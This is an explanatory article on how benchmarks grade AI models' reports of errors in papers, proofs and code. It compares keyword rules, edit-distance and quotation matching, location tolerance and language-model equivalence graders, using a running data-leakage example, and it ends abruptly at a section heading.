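# Grading error-detection reports: keyword matching, language-model equivalence graders and how far to trust them

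## What an error-detection grader does

An error-detection grader is a procedure for scoring tests in which an AI model has to find a mistake in a piece of work, such as a scientific paper, a mathematical proof, a computer program or a long answer to a question. Whoever runs the test already knows of at least one error in the work. The model reads the work and describes in its own words what it thinks is wrong. The grader compares this description with the record of the known error and decides whether the model found it. The model's score is the proportion of errors it finds.

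Such scores matter because language models now do a lot of checking. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reviewed more than 4,700 papers for authors about to submit them to two computer-science conferences. Developers also use models to check other models' output.

A simpler test would ask only whether the document contains an error. That is easy to score, but a model can answer yes for a bad reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) complain that research on AI oversight has mostly looked at whether judges reach the right verdict, and far less at whether they identify the real problem. They make this point in *FindTheFlaws*, a collection of worked answers in which experts marked the errors. A judge who rejects a bad argument for the wrong reason may do worse on the next one. Asking for a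 written explanation addresses this concern but makes grading harder, because people and models can describe the same mistake in many ways.

The model under test is the *detector*. It writes a *report*, and each error it claims in the report is a *finding*. The *answer key* lists all the errors on record for a document, called *known errors*, with descriptions and often locations. The *grader* may be a person, a set of fixed rules or another language model.

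### One known error, five findings

We will use one invented example throughout. A team trains a model to predict a disease from patients' records. The team splits the data into a training set and a test set to see how well the model does on new patients. But before the split, it rescales every feature (age, blood pressure and so on) using the average and spread of the whole dataset. The training data now contains information about the test patients, so the accuracy on the test set may be too high. This kind of error is called data leakage. The answer key reads: "the authors scaled the features using the whole dataset before the training/test split."

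Five findings come back:

1. "data leakage: normalisation statistics include the test set"
2. "the scaler is fitted before the split, so test rows influence training"
3. "data leakage: the same patients appear in both sets"
4. "the preprocessing may bias results"
5. "we checked for data leakage and found none"

Findings 1 and 2 are both correct, although they share almost no words. Finding 3 starts with the same two words as finding 1 but describes a different fault. Finding 5 also contains that phrase, but in a statement that there is no problem.

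Scaling is a form of preprocessing, and leakage does bias results, so finding 4 is true of this paper, but it would also be true of many others. A *match criterion*, the rule for what a finding must say to earn credit, must specify whether a finding this general counts.

### Where the known errors come from

Test authors either plant errors themselves or collect errors that the people responsible for the work later confirmed.

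Researchers were planting errors in papers to test reviewers before language models existed. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about peer review and predatory publishing, researchers once added nine major and five minor errors to three accepted papers and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. On average, the reviewers spotted three or fewer of the nine major errors. Models now plant many of the errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) used them to put 357 errors into 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. One paper reported a speed-up of about 200 times, from 13 hours to 4 minutes. The planted error changed the 4 minutes to 6, which doesn't match the reported speed-up.

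A grader checking reports of planted errors has a detailed answer key. In *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 713 paper-error pairs, the key contains the original passage, the altered passage and an explanation of the error. It also lists the other excerpts that the error affects, because a changed description of an algorithm can falsify a claim made pages later about its running time. For *SciReview*, another benchmark of planted errors, domain experts inserted the errors and wrote a rationale for each by hand.

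The record of planted errors is reliable only if the errors were planted well. Xi and colleagues used two models to insert errors. When people examined 59 insertions from each model, they accepted 53 from one and 57 from the other as real errors. The rest restated an assumption or pointed to a limitation that the paper already had. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Some were made by deleting a sentence, so the grader has to match missing text instead of a faulty passage. Litvak did not check all 100 by hand, and raises the larger concern that nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble the ones researchers make on their own.

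Confirmed errors don't raise that doubt, because they really happened. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected 91 of them from 83 papers for a benchmark named SPOT. Some of the papers had been withdrawn by their authors. For others, the authors had admitted the error in reply to a complaint on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research. The key gives the grader each error's location, a short description and the authors' admission word for word.

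Authors' admissions of error are often too vague to grade against. In *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, Zhang and Abernethy (2025) started with 6,018 candidate papers, all withdrawn over critical errors, and kept 1,225 after a model and then the researchers removed the unsuitable ones. Some authors had written only that they were withdrawing the paper "due to some mistakes". A grader can't use that statement to tell which findings are correct, because it could match all of them or none.

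With programs, a later fix can serve as evidence of an error in place of an admission. For *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) gathered 2,457 bugs that were already present in 20 open-source code repositories at the start of 2025 and that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. This record also has flaws. The researchers checked 100 of these bugs by hand and rejected 12.

Confirmed errors are also a biased sample, because somebody has already caught them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) compared bugs planted in ChatGPT's code with bugs that a human rater had noticed there. The planted bugs were more severe and harder for people to spot.

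### Measuring the detector and measuring the grader

Recall and precision describe the detector. Recall is the share of known errors that it found, and precision is the share of its findings that are right:

recall = TP / (TP + FN)  precision = TP / (TP + FP)

TP (true positives) is the number of known errors the detector found, FN (false negatives) is the number of known errors it missed, and FP (false positives) is the number of its findings that were wrong.

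Recall can be measured with the answer key alone, but measuring precision requires knowing every error in the document. A key rarely lists them all, since a paper with one planted error may contain several others. Most test authors count a finding as wrong if it matches nothing in the key. Son and colleagues do so because they consider genuine errors outside their key very unlikely. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) applies the same rule to 150 planted errors, and acknowledges that a correct finding about an older defect counts against the detector. This rule can make precision look much lower than it is. Paina and colleagues had a panel of models examine findings that matched nothing in their key, and the panel confirmed 84% of them as real bugs. They estimate that even a perfect bug finder would score only 26–47% precision against that key. Litvak does not report precision.

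A grader's sensitivity is the share of true matches it accepts, and its specificity is the share of non-matches it rejects. In the example, crediting finding 3 would be a *false acceptance*, and refusing finding 2, perhaps because the words "data leakage" are missing, would be a *false rejection*.

An example with invented counts shows how the two pairs interact. A detector reads 100 documents, each with one known error, and writes 300 findings. Careful readers determine which findings name the known error, and the grader grades the same findings separately.

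| | Names the known error | Does not name it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 54 | 12 (false acceptances) | 66 |
| Grader rejects | 6 (false rejections) | 228 | 234 |
| Total | 60 | 240 | 300 |

The two middle columns give the grader's sensitivity, which is 54/60, or 90%, and its specificity, which is 228/240, or 95%. The detector's true recall and precision come from the bottom row. If no document has more than one matching finding, the detector found 60 of the 100 known errors, a recall of 60%. If the key is complete, the detector's precision is 60/300, or 20%.

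Without careful readers, the test's authors have only the table's right-hand column, where the grader accepts 66 findings. If those 66 all belong to different documents, the authors will publish a recall of 66% and a precision of 22%. The grader judged 282 of the 300 findings correctly and still added six points to the detector's recall. Non-matches outnumber matches four to one in this table, so even a low rate of false acceptance adds more findings than false rejections remove.

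### From human judges to automatic graders

People did this grading by hand for CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to write critiques of code. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review, and were supposed to confirm that a critic model missed it in at least one of three attempts. Contractors then compared four critiques of the same program without knowing who or what had written them. Using the description of the bug, they rated whether each critique had pointed it out, from 1 (definitely missed) to 7 (definitely included). The researchers called this measure "critique-bug inclusion". The midpoint of the scale meant "I'm unsure", and a critique as vague as finding 4 might well have been rated there.

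The judge was often the person who had inserted the bug because, as OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) explains, that person could "easily tell when a critique caught their inserted bug". Contractors also did not have to verify every obscure claim in a critique, and they agreed with one another more on whether it caught the bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained invented problems. However, contractors rated their own explanations more generously than independent raters did when these were among the critiques, so for the final evaluation the researchers let nobody rate a critique that they had written.

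This takes skilled people and a lot of their time. OpenAI's contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, and the data collection ran for several months. Scientific papers require scarcer specialists, and Zhang and Abernethy cite the "daunting cost" of recruiting them as the reason for using models instead. The volume of output adds to the work. Son and colleagues ran ten models eight times each over 83 papers, which produced 6,640 reports. In a single run over the PROBE repositories, one model produced 8,285 findings, each of which could in principle match any bug on record for its repository. Each new detector produces a new set of reports, so the work has to be done again.

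Automatic graders took over most of this work. A *text matcher* uses fixed rules to compare words, quotations or locations. An *equivalence grader* is a language model that judges whether a finding and a known error describe the same mistake. McAleese and colleagues already used GPT-4 to replicate their human ratings in some side experiments. Many recent tests combine the two methods. For example, Paina and colleagues used fixed rules to discard pairs that clearly didn't match and sent the rest to a model, at a cost of about $5–8 per 1,000 findings. Zubeldia and colleagues used a panel of three models from different companies, which produced 4,084 verdicts.

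Grading is easier than detecting errors, because the grader does not have to work out whether the paper is wrong. This makes it less risky to give the job to a model. Zubeldia and colleagues describe the task as a lookup against the record of planted errors, and the model that Son and colleagues use compares two descriptions without assessing whether either is correct. The grader can still make mistakes, as finding 4 suggests, so careful test authors add a *human audit*, in which people judge a sample of the findings and compare their verdicts with the grader's. Jayaram and colleagues tested their tool on only 29 known errors, so one of them could audit every grade. Zubeldia and colleagues audited one paper out of 30, which required 144 decisions from a single annotator, and they did not have the resources to audit a second.

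## Deciding what counts as finding the error

The match criterion determines whether finding 4 in the leakage example, "the preprocessing may bias results", earns credit. Test authors have chosen very different criteria. Some credit any finding that points to the right place, while others want the detector to explain the mistake.

### Five criteria, from loose to strict

A criterion about location works only if findings cite passages. Suppose findings 1, 2 and 4 cite the sentence about scaling, finding 3 cites the table of patients, and finding 5 cites nothing.

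The answer key also needs an addition, because its entry records what the authors did but not why it was wrong. For the two strictest criteria, suppose the entry continues, "so information about the test patients reached the training data, and the reported accuracy may be too high."

| Criterion | A finding earns credit if it... | Findings credited | Ruling on finding 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same location | cites the passage in the key | 1, 2, 4 | Yes: it cites the sentence about scaling |
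| Same topic | is about data leakage | 1, 2, 3, 5 | No: it mentions bias, which has many other causes |
| Same mistake | identifies the scaling with the whole dataset | 1, 2 | No: it identifies no particular step |
| Same mistake, right reason | also explains that test data reached the training data | 1, 2 | No: it gives no reason |
| Same mistake, right reason and consequence | also warns that the accuracy may be too high | none | No: it mentions biased results but not what biased them |

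If five detectors had each written one of these findings, the number of successes would be three, four, two, two or zero, depending on the criterion.

Location and topic are both loose criteria. A grader that matches on location credits finding 4 even if the detector had no good reason to point there. A grader that matches on topic credits finding 3, which describes a different fault, and finding 5, which reports no fault. Requiring a finding to claim that something is wrong removes finding 5 under every criterion. Topic matching also depends on how the test authors name the topic. If they called it "preprocessing" instead of "data leakage", finding 4 would pass and finding 3 probably wouldn't.

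Under the same-mistake criterion, the detector has to identify what the authors did wrong. Zhang and Abernethy use a criterion of this kind, instructing their model graders to look for "exactly the same problem" as in the key. None of the five findings shows how this differs from also requiring the right reason, but this one would: "the authors scaled the whole dataset before splitting it, which is wrong because age should stay in years". The detector has picked out the right step but misunderstood why it is wrong. An author who received this comment might recheck the scaling and notice the leakage, but the same detector would also object to scaling done properly. Recchia and colleagues had this worry about judges who reach the right verdict for the wrong reason.

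If a finding must also state the error's consequence, none of the findings earns credit. Finding 2 comes closest, but it mentions only the influence on training. Finding 4 is the only one that mentions the results, and it doesn't identify the mistake. A criterion this strict mostly measures how fully a detector writes, since a reader who understands leakage can work out its effect on the accuracy. The criterion makes more sense in a test where the detector must also judge how serious each error is.

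### What "logical equivalence" means here

A grader can match a finding to a known error by judging whether both describe the same mistake in the document. This is also called "logical equivalence", though the term is looser here than in formal logic, where two statements are equivalent if each implies the other.

The formal definition would reject some good matches. A reader with the paper open can see that findings 1 and 2 refer to the same step, but they are not formally equivalent. The normalisation statistics could include the test set even if the authors had fitted the scaler after the split, which would make finding 1 true and finding 2 false.

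In mathematics, the formal definition would also accept some very bad matches. Suppose someone can prove that Lemmas 5 and 7 of a paper are both false. Then "Lemma 5 is false" and "Lemma 7 is false" are both theorems, and any two theorems imply each other because each follows from the axioms alone. The formal definition would therefore match the two errors even if they were unrelated.

If A is formally equivalent to B and B to C, then A is also equivalent to C. Matches between error descriptions don't always work this way, as Paina and colleagues point out for bug reports. A finding that the authors did "all the preprocessing" before the split could reasonably match one about scaling and also one about filling in missing values, even though those are different steps. A grader should therefore compare each finding directly with the known error, not with another finding that has already matched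 it.

Many correct findings are more specific than the key. For example, a detector might report that "the authors scaled blood pressure using the average of all 900 patients, 180 of whom they later used for testing". If this is true, then so is the key's statement that the authors scaled with the whole dataset. The reverse doesn't hold, because nobody could work out the 900 patients or the blood pressure from the key. A finding with this one-way entailment should earn credit, because the detector has found the mistake and described one instance of it.

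By contrast, the known error implies finding 4, but finding 4 doesn't imply the known error. A grader can therefore credit any finding that implies the known error, whether or not the known error implies the finding. This rule needs a limit on extra material, because a finding that lists ten faults, including the scaling, also implies the known error.

### The repair test

Informal descriptions can make it hard to judge whether one implies the other. A more practical test is whether fixing the cause of one problem would also fix the other. Paina and colleagues use this repair test to match findings with bugs.

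The test works well on findings 1, 2 and 3. Calculating the scaling statistics from the training set alone would fix the problem in findings 1 and 2, but not the one in finding 3, because the same patients would still appear in both sets. The words "data leakage", which findings 1 and 3 share, don't affect the decision.

Identifying a bug by its fix also helps when one mistake has several symptoms. In the instructions for building their answer key, Paina and colleagues give the example of a fault in reading web addresses that crashes both a command-line tool and a server. The two crashes may look unrelated to the people who report them, but they count as one bug because repairing the code that reads the addresses stops both.

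The test gives the wrong answer when one rewrite removes two separate errors. Suppose that finding 3 is also true of the paper, and that the authors respond to criticism by replacing their data-preparation code. The new code assigns each patient to only one set and then fits the scaler on the training data, which removes both errors even though they are different mistakes. Deleting a theorem similarly removes every error in its proof. The test should therefore consider the smallest change that would correct each problem on its own. Paina and colleagues apply a stricter rule of this kind when they merge duplicate entries in their key, keeping two different defects in one function separate. But when they validated their matching method, all of the grader's errors involved three pairs of bugs for which it was debatable whether one fix would resolve both.

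A finding that describes only a symptom can also pass. If a detector writes that "the accuracy on the test set looks too high", correcting the scaling would resolve the complaint, even though the detector hasn't identified the mistake. This leniency may suit software, where a maintainer can often trace a crash to its cause, but it is less suitable for a test of reviewing, where tracing the cause is most of the work.

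Two people may repair the same mistake differently. With the speed-up error that Zubeldia and colleagues planted, a detector can't tell whether the altered time or the claimed speed-up is wrong. It might recommend changing the speed-up from about 200 times to 130, which is what 13 hours and 6 minutes would give. The finding should count because this repair, though different from the one in the key, removes the same contradiction.

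Finding 4 is too vague for the repair test. "Fix the preprocessing" would cover any fault in the preprocessing, so the answer to the test would be yes for any such fault. A grader should apply the test only to findings that identify something specific to change.

### How exact a location has to be

Locations seem easier to compare than explanations, but they vary in size. The proof of a theorem may contain several propositions, each with its own proof. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, had to decide which size to use when they tested a new way of checking proofs. In their method, a language model rewrites a proof as short, self-contained modules and checks each one separately. They compared this with a model that reads the whole paper at once. One of their tests uses 100 mathematics papers with 109 errors that the papers'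 authors later corrected. The answer key gives only the location of each error, such as "Lemma 4.1".

Suppose the key places the error in Theorem 1, and a detector reports an error in Proposition 1.1, which is part of the proof of Theorem 1. *Inclusive* grading credits this finding because the reported location lies inside the key's. *Strict* grading requires a location at the same level of the proof, so the detector would have to name Theorem 1 itself.

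Inclusive grading can credit a finding about the wrong proposition, since the author who corrected Theorem 1 may have been thinking of Proposition 1.2. Strict grading can deny credit to a detector for being more precise than the key. It also depends heavily on labels. Under the strict instructions, "Theorem 19, equation (4.2)" matches Theorem 19, but an unnumbered claim within the same proof does not.

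Barkallah and colleagues compared the two rules on a subset of 35 problems. Their method beat the whole-paper approach under both, and its lead was larger under strict grading. They plot these results but don't give a figure for the change. The larger lead doesn't necessarily mean that the method found more errors, since a detector also scores better under strict grading if it names the enclosing theorem. They used inclusive grading for their main results because they think it's the better rule. Their method has a smaller lead under that rule, which makes the main comparison easier to believe.

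Test authors also have to decide whether a detector gets credit for flagging later passages that depend on an error. In the 100 papers, a finding about a result that uses the faulty theorem gets no credit, even if the detector discusses the theorem at length. Barkallah and colleagues also use Hard2Verify, a collection of competition-level proofs with a label for each step. Under its instructions, a step counts as incorrect if it relies on an earlier error. A detector that flags only the last step of a bad argument therefore gets credit for that step, even though it missed the original error.

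An exact location doesn't show that the detector identified the error. The detector may correctly cite Lemma 4.1 but object to a valid step in it. Barkallah and colleagues acknowledge that location is only a proxy for identifying the error, and they built a smaller test with a more detailed answer key. It has 16 proofs, 13 of them flawed, and 24 errors taken from mathematicians' referee reports. The model that grades the findings must first state the "concrete essence" of the known error in one sentence. This might be a missing condition, or a claim that holds only almost everywhere but is used everywhere in the proof. The model then credits a finding only if it identifies the same defect, not just the same region of the proof.

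In effect, this requires a finding to identify the same mistake and give the right reason, which is hard to judge even with such careful instructions. The researchers checked eight findings that the grader had accepted and agreed with six, one of which also contained superfluous material. Eight findings are too few to estimate an error rate, but the two wrong acceptances are a reason not to rely on the wording of the instructions alone.

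### Errors with several parts

A known error may also have several parts. Suppose the key reads, "the authors used the whole dataset both to scale the features and to choose which features to keep". A detector that mentions only the scaling has found part of the error.

One solution is partial credit. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriPhy*, use it to test a system that checks AI-generated videos for physical and other errors. The matching problem is the same as for text. A person watched each video and wrote down where it failed to follow its prompt. One prompt, for example, asked for a hand that grabs at a floating ping-pong ball and misses, but in the video the hand catches it. The grader compares each flaw the person noted with the system's findings. A match is *whole* if both describe the same defect and *partial* if the finding identifies at least one aspect of a compound defect.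 Each finding can match only one flaw.

The researchers count partial matches as found. The table shows how recall on their 304 flaws changes if only whole matches count. The baseline is an existing method that asks a model one yes-or-no question for each claim in the prompt.

| System | Whole matches | Partial matches | Recall, whole only | Recall, whole and partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriPhy | 191 | 37 | 62.8% | 75.0% |
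| Question-by-question baseline | 125 | 39 | 41.1% | 53.9% |

Counting partial matches raises both systems' scores by 12 to 13 percentage points, so VeriPhy's lead stays at about 21 or 22 points. Counting them therefore doesn't change which system scores higher, but it does change the estimate of how many flaws VeriPhy finds.

Counting partial matches also affects recall more for some kinds of flaw than for others. For wrong counts, such as too many objects in a scene, Xu and colleagues report 18 of 37 flaws found, but 8 of the 18 are partial matches. Without them, recall falls from 49% to 27%. For garbled on-screen text, all 21 matches are whole, so recall is 84% either way. A single recall figure hides this difference, so test authors who give partial credit should report whole and partial matches separately, as Xu and colleagues do.

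Partial matches vary widely in how much of an error they cover. Under the "at least one aspect" rule, a finding that captures one of an error's five parts counts the same as one that captures four. Giving half a point for each partial match would lower the total, but both findings would still get the same score.

Whether an error is compound depends partly on how the annotator described it. In the VeriPhy test, a single annotator described each flaw, and another might have divided some of them into two. Test authors can avoid partial credit by splitting compound entries before grading. In the leakage example, scaling and choosing features would become two known errors, and a detector that mentions only the scaling would find one of the two. With a single entry, the same detector would score zero, a half or one, depending on the rule. But splitting gives a paper with one complicated mistake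 more weight in the total than a paper with one simple mistake.

### When the answer key is vague

No criterion can require more detail than the key contains. The revision notes behind the 100 mathematics papers vary widely in detail. One author wrote only "Minor corrections to Theorem 1.5 and Lemma 2.1", which lets a grader check only the location. Another explained that the proof of Lemma 5 wrongly assumes that one set lies inside another, because it overlooks one of the two equations that define the larger set. With that note, a grader could check both the mistake and the reason for it.

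Detailed notes are scarce. The model that Zhang and Abernethy used to screen withdrawal notes classified just over a third of them as clearly specifying the error, and many of those were still unusable. Some blamed a problem that nobody could detect from the paper alone, such as a bug in the authors' code. Others all gave the same reason, "a crucial sign error in equation 1", which the researchers suspected was a template from the early years of the preprint server arXiv. That note may not describe what was wrong with any of those papers, even though it looks precise and a grader could easily apply it.

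Even a usable withdrawal note can omit details, and a grading model may guess them. In one of Zhang and Abernethy's cases, the note placed the error in equation 13, while the detector reported a missing factor in an equation without a number. The grading model judged it "extremely likely" that this was equation 13. Someone could check this by counting the equations in the paper. But if a note gives only an equation number, matching the equation doesn't show that the missing factor was the error the author meant.

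Test authors can drop such an entry, or grade it by location alone and report it separately. If a corrected version of the paper exists, comparing it with the original may supply the missing detail. Telling the grader to be stricter doesn't help much, because the entry still lacks the detail needed to check the finding.

### Writing the criterion down

A usable criterion can be a few sentences long. For the leakage example, it might read: "Credit a finding if it claims that something is wrong and identifies the scaling of features with data from the test patients. It may be more specific than the answer key but not more general. It does not have to explain why this is wrong or what follows from it."

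People will still disagree about cases that these sentences don't foresee, so the criterion should come with examples and a ruling on each:

| Borderline finding | Credit? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "the preprocessing may bias results" | No | It identifies no particular step |
| "the average used to scale blood pressure includes the test patients" | Yes | It describes one instance of the mistake |
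| "the authors may have scaled the features before splitting the data" | Yes | The wording is tentative, but it identifies the right step |
| "the authors scaled the whole dataset before splitting it, which is wrong because age should stay in years" | Yes | The reason is wrong, but this criterion does not ask for one |
| "the accuracy on the test set looks too high" | No | It describes a symptom |
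| "the scaling, the split or the sample size could be at fault" | No | It lists possibilities and does not explain what is wrong with the scaling |

Other test authors might reasonably rule differently, especially on the finding about age. They should decide before they grade, because someone who already knows which detector wrote a finding may favour that detector without noticing. A good way to collect borderline cases is to have two people separately grade a small batch of findings from documents that will not appear in the final test. Each disagreement then needs a ruling or a clearer sentence in the criterion.

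The published results should include the exact wording of the grader's instructions, since a few words can change the score. Zhang and Abernethy found that one of their two model graders accepted even more findings after they removed the phrase "exactly the same problem" from its instructions. The overall pattern across detectors stayed the same, but hit rates measured with and without the phrase are not comparable.

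## Matching by keywords, quotations and locations

A text matcher can't directly apply a criterion such as "identifies the scaling of features with data from the test patients", so test authors have to replace it with something a fixed rule can check, usually a keyword, a quoted passage or a line number. The matcher misgrades any finding that satisfies the rule or the criterion but not both.

### Keyword rules

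The simplest rule looks for particular words. Ilić Vulićević (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Locally Deployed LLMs for Bug Detection in Python*, used one to grade two small models, LLaMA 3.2 and Mistral, running on a laptop. Each model read 349 faulty functions from real Python projects, one at a time. The prompt stated that the function contained a bug and asked the model to find it and explain how to fix it. The grader then worked in four steps:

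1. Collect the words in the developers' corrected lines that do not appear in the buggy version.
2. Drop common English words and anything shorter than four characters.
3. Label the response "correct" if it contains at least one of the remaining keywords.
4. Otherwise, label it "partial" if it contains a word such as "bug", "issue" or "error", and "wrong" if it doesn't.

LLaMA 3.2 scored 43.3% and Mistral 44.4%. Nearly half of all responses were graded "partial", which Ilić Vulićević takes as a sign that the models often found the problem area but not the exact fault. The grading rule can't support that interpretation, because the prompt contains the word "bug" and a model could be graded "partial" for repeating the question.

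The choice of keywords may also explain some of the differences in score between types of bug. Both models scored zero on the four bugs that involved converting between data types. Python's conversions include "int" and "str", which step 2 discards as too short, so a correct answer that used those names would have earned no credit for them. Both models scored about 60%, well above their overall accuracy, on missing checks for "None", Python's marker for an absent value. Step 2 keeps "None" because it has four letters, and a response might well mention it while discussing some other fault.

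Ilić Vulićević inspected 50 responses by hand and reports high agreement with the automatic labels, but gives no figure. The paper calls the accuracy a "lower bound" because a correct answer in different words earns no credit. It also acknowledges that a keyword can appear by coincidence, sometimes inside a longer word. These matches raise the score, so the true accuracy could be higher or lower than the published one.

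The leakage example shows how errors in both directions can hide in a total. Suppose the rule accepts any finding that contains the phrase "data leakage":

| Finding | Keyword rule | Names the known error? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "data leakage: normalisation statistics include the test set" | Accepts | Yes |
| 2. "the scaler is fitted before the split, so test rows influence training" | Rejects | Yes |
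| 3. "data leakage: the same patients appear in both sets" | Accepts | No |
| 4. "the preprocessing may bias results" | Rejects | No |
| 5. "we checked for data leakage and found none" | Accepts | No |

Three of the rule's five verdicts are wrong, even though its total of three hits is only one more than the correct count. Finding 1 is the only correct finding that gets credit.

Adding "scaler" to the keywords lets in finding 2, and blocking the phrase "found none" keeps out finding 5, so the patched rule grades all five findings correctly. But it would reject a correct finding worded "the authors looked for data leakage and found none, but their scaler used the test rows". Test authors who keep adjusting keywords to fit reports they have already seen can't expect the rule to work as well on new ones.

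### Edit distance

A grader can measure how similar two passages are instead of looking for single words. In FLAWS, by Xi and colleagues, the detector flags excerpts from the paper as containing errors, and the grader measures how similar each excerpt is to the passages in the answer key.

The measure is the word-level Levenshtein distance: the smallest number of words that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer text gives a score between 0 and 1:

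similarity = 1 − (word-level Levenshtein distance ÷ number of words in the longer text)

A similarity above 0.5 counts as a match. Suppose the faulty passage in the leakage paper is "We scaled all features using the whole dataset before splitting", which has ten words. The table shows how four excerpts or comments would score.

| Detector's text | Edits needed | Similarity | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
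| "We scaled features using the whole dataset" | 3 | 1 − 3/10 = 0.7 | Accept |
| "using the whole dataset" | 6 | 1 − 6/10 = 0.4 | Reject |
| "The authors fitted the scaler on test patients too" | 10 | 1 − 10/10 = 0 | Reject |
| "We scaled no features using the whole dataset before splitting" | 1 | 1 − 1/10 = 0.9 | Accept |

The second detector quoted exactly the words that matter and lost credit for leaving out the rest. The third described the mistake correctly in its own words and scored zero. The fourth text had the opposite meaning to the paper's and scored highest. Detectors in FLAWS are meant to return excerpts, so the last two cases should be rare there, but they would be common in free-text reports.

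A detector may also quote too much. If it returns the ten-word sentence together with the next sentence, which has 30 words, the similarity falls to 1 − 30/40, or 0.25. Xi and colleagues avoid this by comparing runs of consecutive sentences. For a key passage x and an excerpt y, the final score is the larger of two numbers:

- the best similarity between any run of sentences in x and the whole of y
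- the best similarity between the whole of x and any run of sentences in y

In the example, the first sentence of the excerpt matches the key passage exactly, so the score rises to 1. But a detector could now exploit the rule by quoting the entire paper, so the instructions allow at most ten excerpts, none longer than the longest passage in the key for that error.

Xi and colleagues considered three other measures. *Embeddings* represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, so texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They tolerate paraphrase, but a paper often contains several passages with much the same meaning, and a detector could get credit for quoting the wrong one. Character-level distance penalises small differences in punctuation and formatting too heavily. *Jaccard similarity* divides the number of distinct words two texts share by the number of distinct words that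 appear in either. It ignores word order, so it can't distinguish "algorithm A is better than B" from "algorithm B is better than A".

Levenshtein distance does account for word order, but it wouldn't reject that pair either, because two replacements in six words give a similarity of 0.67, above the threshold. Xi and colleagues set the threshold by hand on a small set of examples, and a higher one would reject more of the shortened quotations that a human would accept.

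In the published scores, an error counts as found if either the edit-distance rule or a language model accepts the excerpt. Human annotators mostly agreed with these combined verdicts. The language model can credit a detector that quoted too little, but it can't reject a bad match that the edit-distance rule accepts.

The researchers used the edit-distance rule alone at an earlier stage, when removing easy errors from the benchmark. They asked the model that had inserted each error to find it again, and discarded the error if the model succeeded. If the rule wrongly rejected a correct answer, an easy error would stay in the test.

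### Quotations

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), a comparison of AI tools for reviewing papers, also combines a text rule with a language model, but a comment must pass both. The text rule checks whether the passage quoted in the comment approximately contains the altered text. A language model then rates whether the comment's explanation identifies the same error, which should exclude comments that quote the right sentence for the wrong reason.

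The drawback is that a false rejection by the text rule is final. In the speed-up error that Zubeldia and colleagues planted, the altered text is a running time of 6 minutes, which contradicts the claim that the method is about 200 times faster. A reviewer could notice the contradiction but quote only the claim. That comment would be right, but the text rule would reject it before it reached the language model, because the quotation doesn't contain the altered text. Listing every affected passage in the answer key, as Xi and colleagues do, makes this less likely, but it also gives an irrelevant finding more passages to match by accident.

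Rules that look for one text inside another need to limit the length of the text they search. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *HLSDebugger*, tested models on code that describes computer hardware. To grade a proposed correction, they removed spaces and special characters and checked whether the model's output contained the correct snippet. A long enough output could contain almost any short snippet, so they limited outputs to three times the snippet's length. The rule still rejects corrections that are different from the snippet but equally good.

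Long quotations cause a similar problem in error reports. If the grader checks only whether a quotation contains the altered text, a detector that copies a whole paragraph into each finding will score better than one that quotes only a phrase, even if both are equally good at finding errors.

### Line numbers and steps

Matching on location avoids the problem of wording, but test authors still have to decide how much overlap is enough. *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025) reports both exact matches and partial overlap for bugs that cover several lines. If the faulty lines are 40 to 43 and the detector names lines 42 to 45, it scores zero under an exact-match rule. Under partial overlap, it has a precision of 50%, because two of the four lines it named are faulty, and a recall of 50%, because it named two of the four faulty lines. Both figures are necessary, because a detector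 that names lines 1 to 100 has a recall of 100% but a precision of 4%.

Another approach is to accept a location that is slightly off. *CTE-Bench* (2026), a test built on simulated software services, includes a task in which models compare two versions of a program and give the line that changed. In the first pilot, the program text began with a blank line, so a model that counted from the first visible line of code was off by one even if it had found the right place. The released version removes the blank line and prints the line numbers.

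The reported scores depend heavily on the tolerance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the exact line for 54.8% of the changes and came within one line for 91.2%. The benchmark doesn't allow a tolerance of two lines because some of the possible changes are only a few lines apart, so a wrong answer could be accepted as a near miss.

A wider tolerance also makes lucky guesses more likely. In a program of 200 lines, accepting guesses within one line of the error raises the chance of a random hit from 0.5% to about 1.5%, which hardly matters. In an argument of ten steps, accepting guesses within one step raises it from 10% to 30%, or to 20% if the error is in the first or last step.

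*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) measured this effect for models that look for the faulty step in a piece of reasoning. In one condition, accepting an answer within one step raised the average score by 11.1 percentage points, but it raised the score from random guessing by 13.6 points. In another, the gains were 13.9 and 18.5 points. The extra hits are therefore no evidence that the models were nearly right. To correct for luck, the paper uses a skill score:

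skill = (score − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

The chance-corrected score is 0 for a detector that does no better than guessing and 1 for a perfect one. In the first condition it was 0.199 for exact matches and 0.201 when answers one step away also counted, so the tolerance made almost no difference. The correction also matters when detectors differ in how often they report an error, because flagging more often can raise the uncorrected score by giving a detector more chances to hit the right step by luck.

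The length of what a detector flags has the same effect. *MedHal-Loc* (2026) compares methods for locating false statements in medical answers. Some methods flag whole sentences, while others flag short three-part statements. The grader accepts a flagged unit if it shares any content word with the false passage, so a whole sentence is more likely to match by chance. To correct for this, the benchmark subtracts the score each method would get by choosing at random among its own units.

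Wang and colleagues' results show that the choice of rule can change which detector comes first. GPT-4 ranked the faulty line first in 19.7% of code samples, compared with 15.5% for Gemma-7B, a small open model. When the faulty line could be anywhere in a model's top five, GPT-4 scored 54.7% and Gemma-7B 60.7%.

### Combining words and locations

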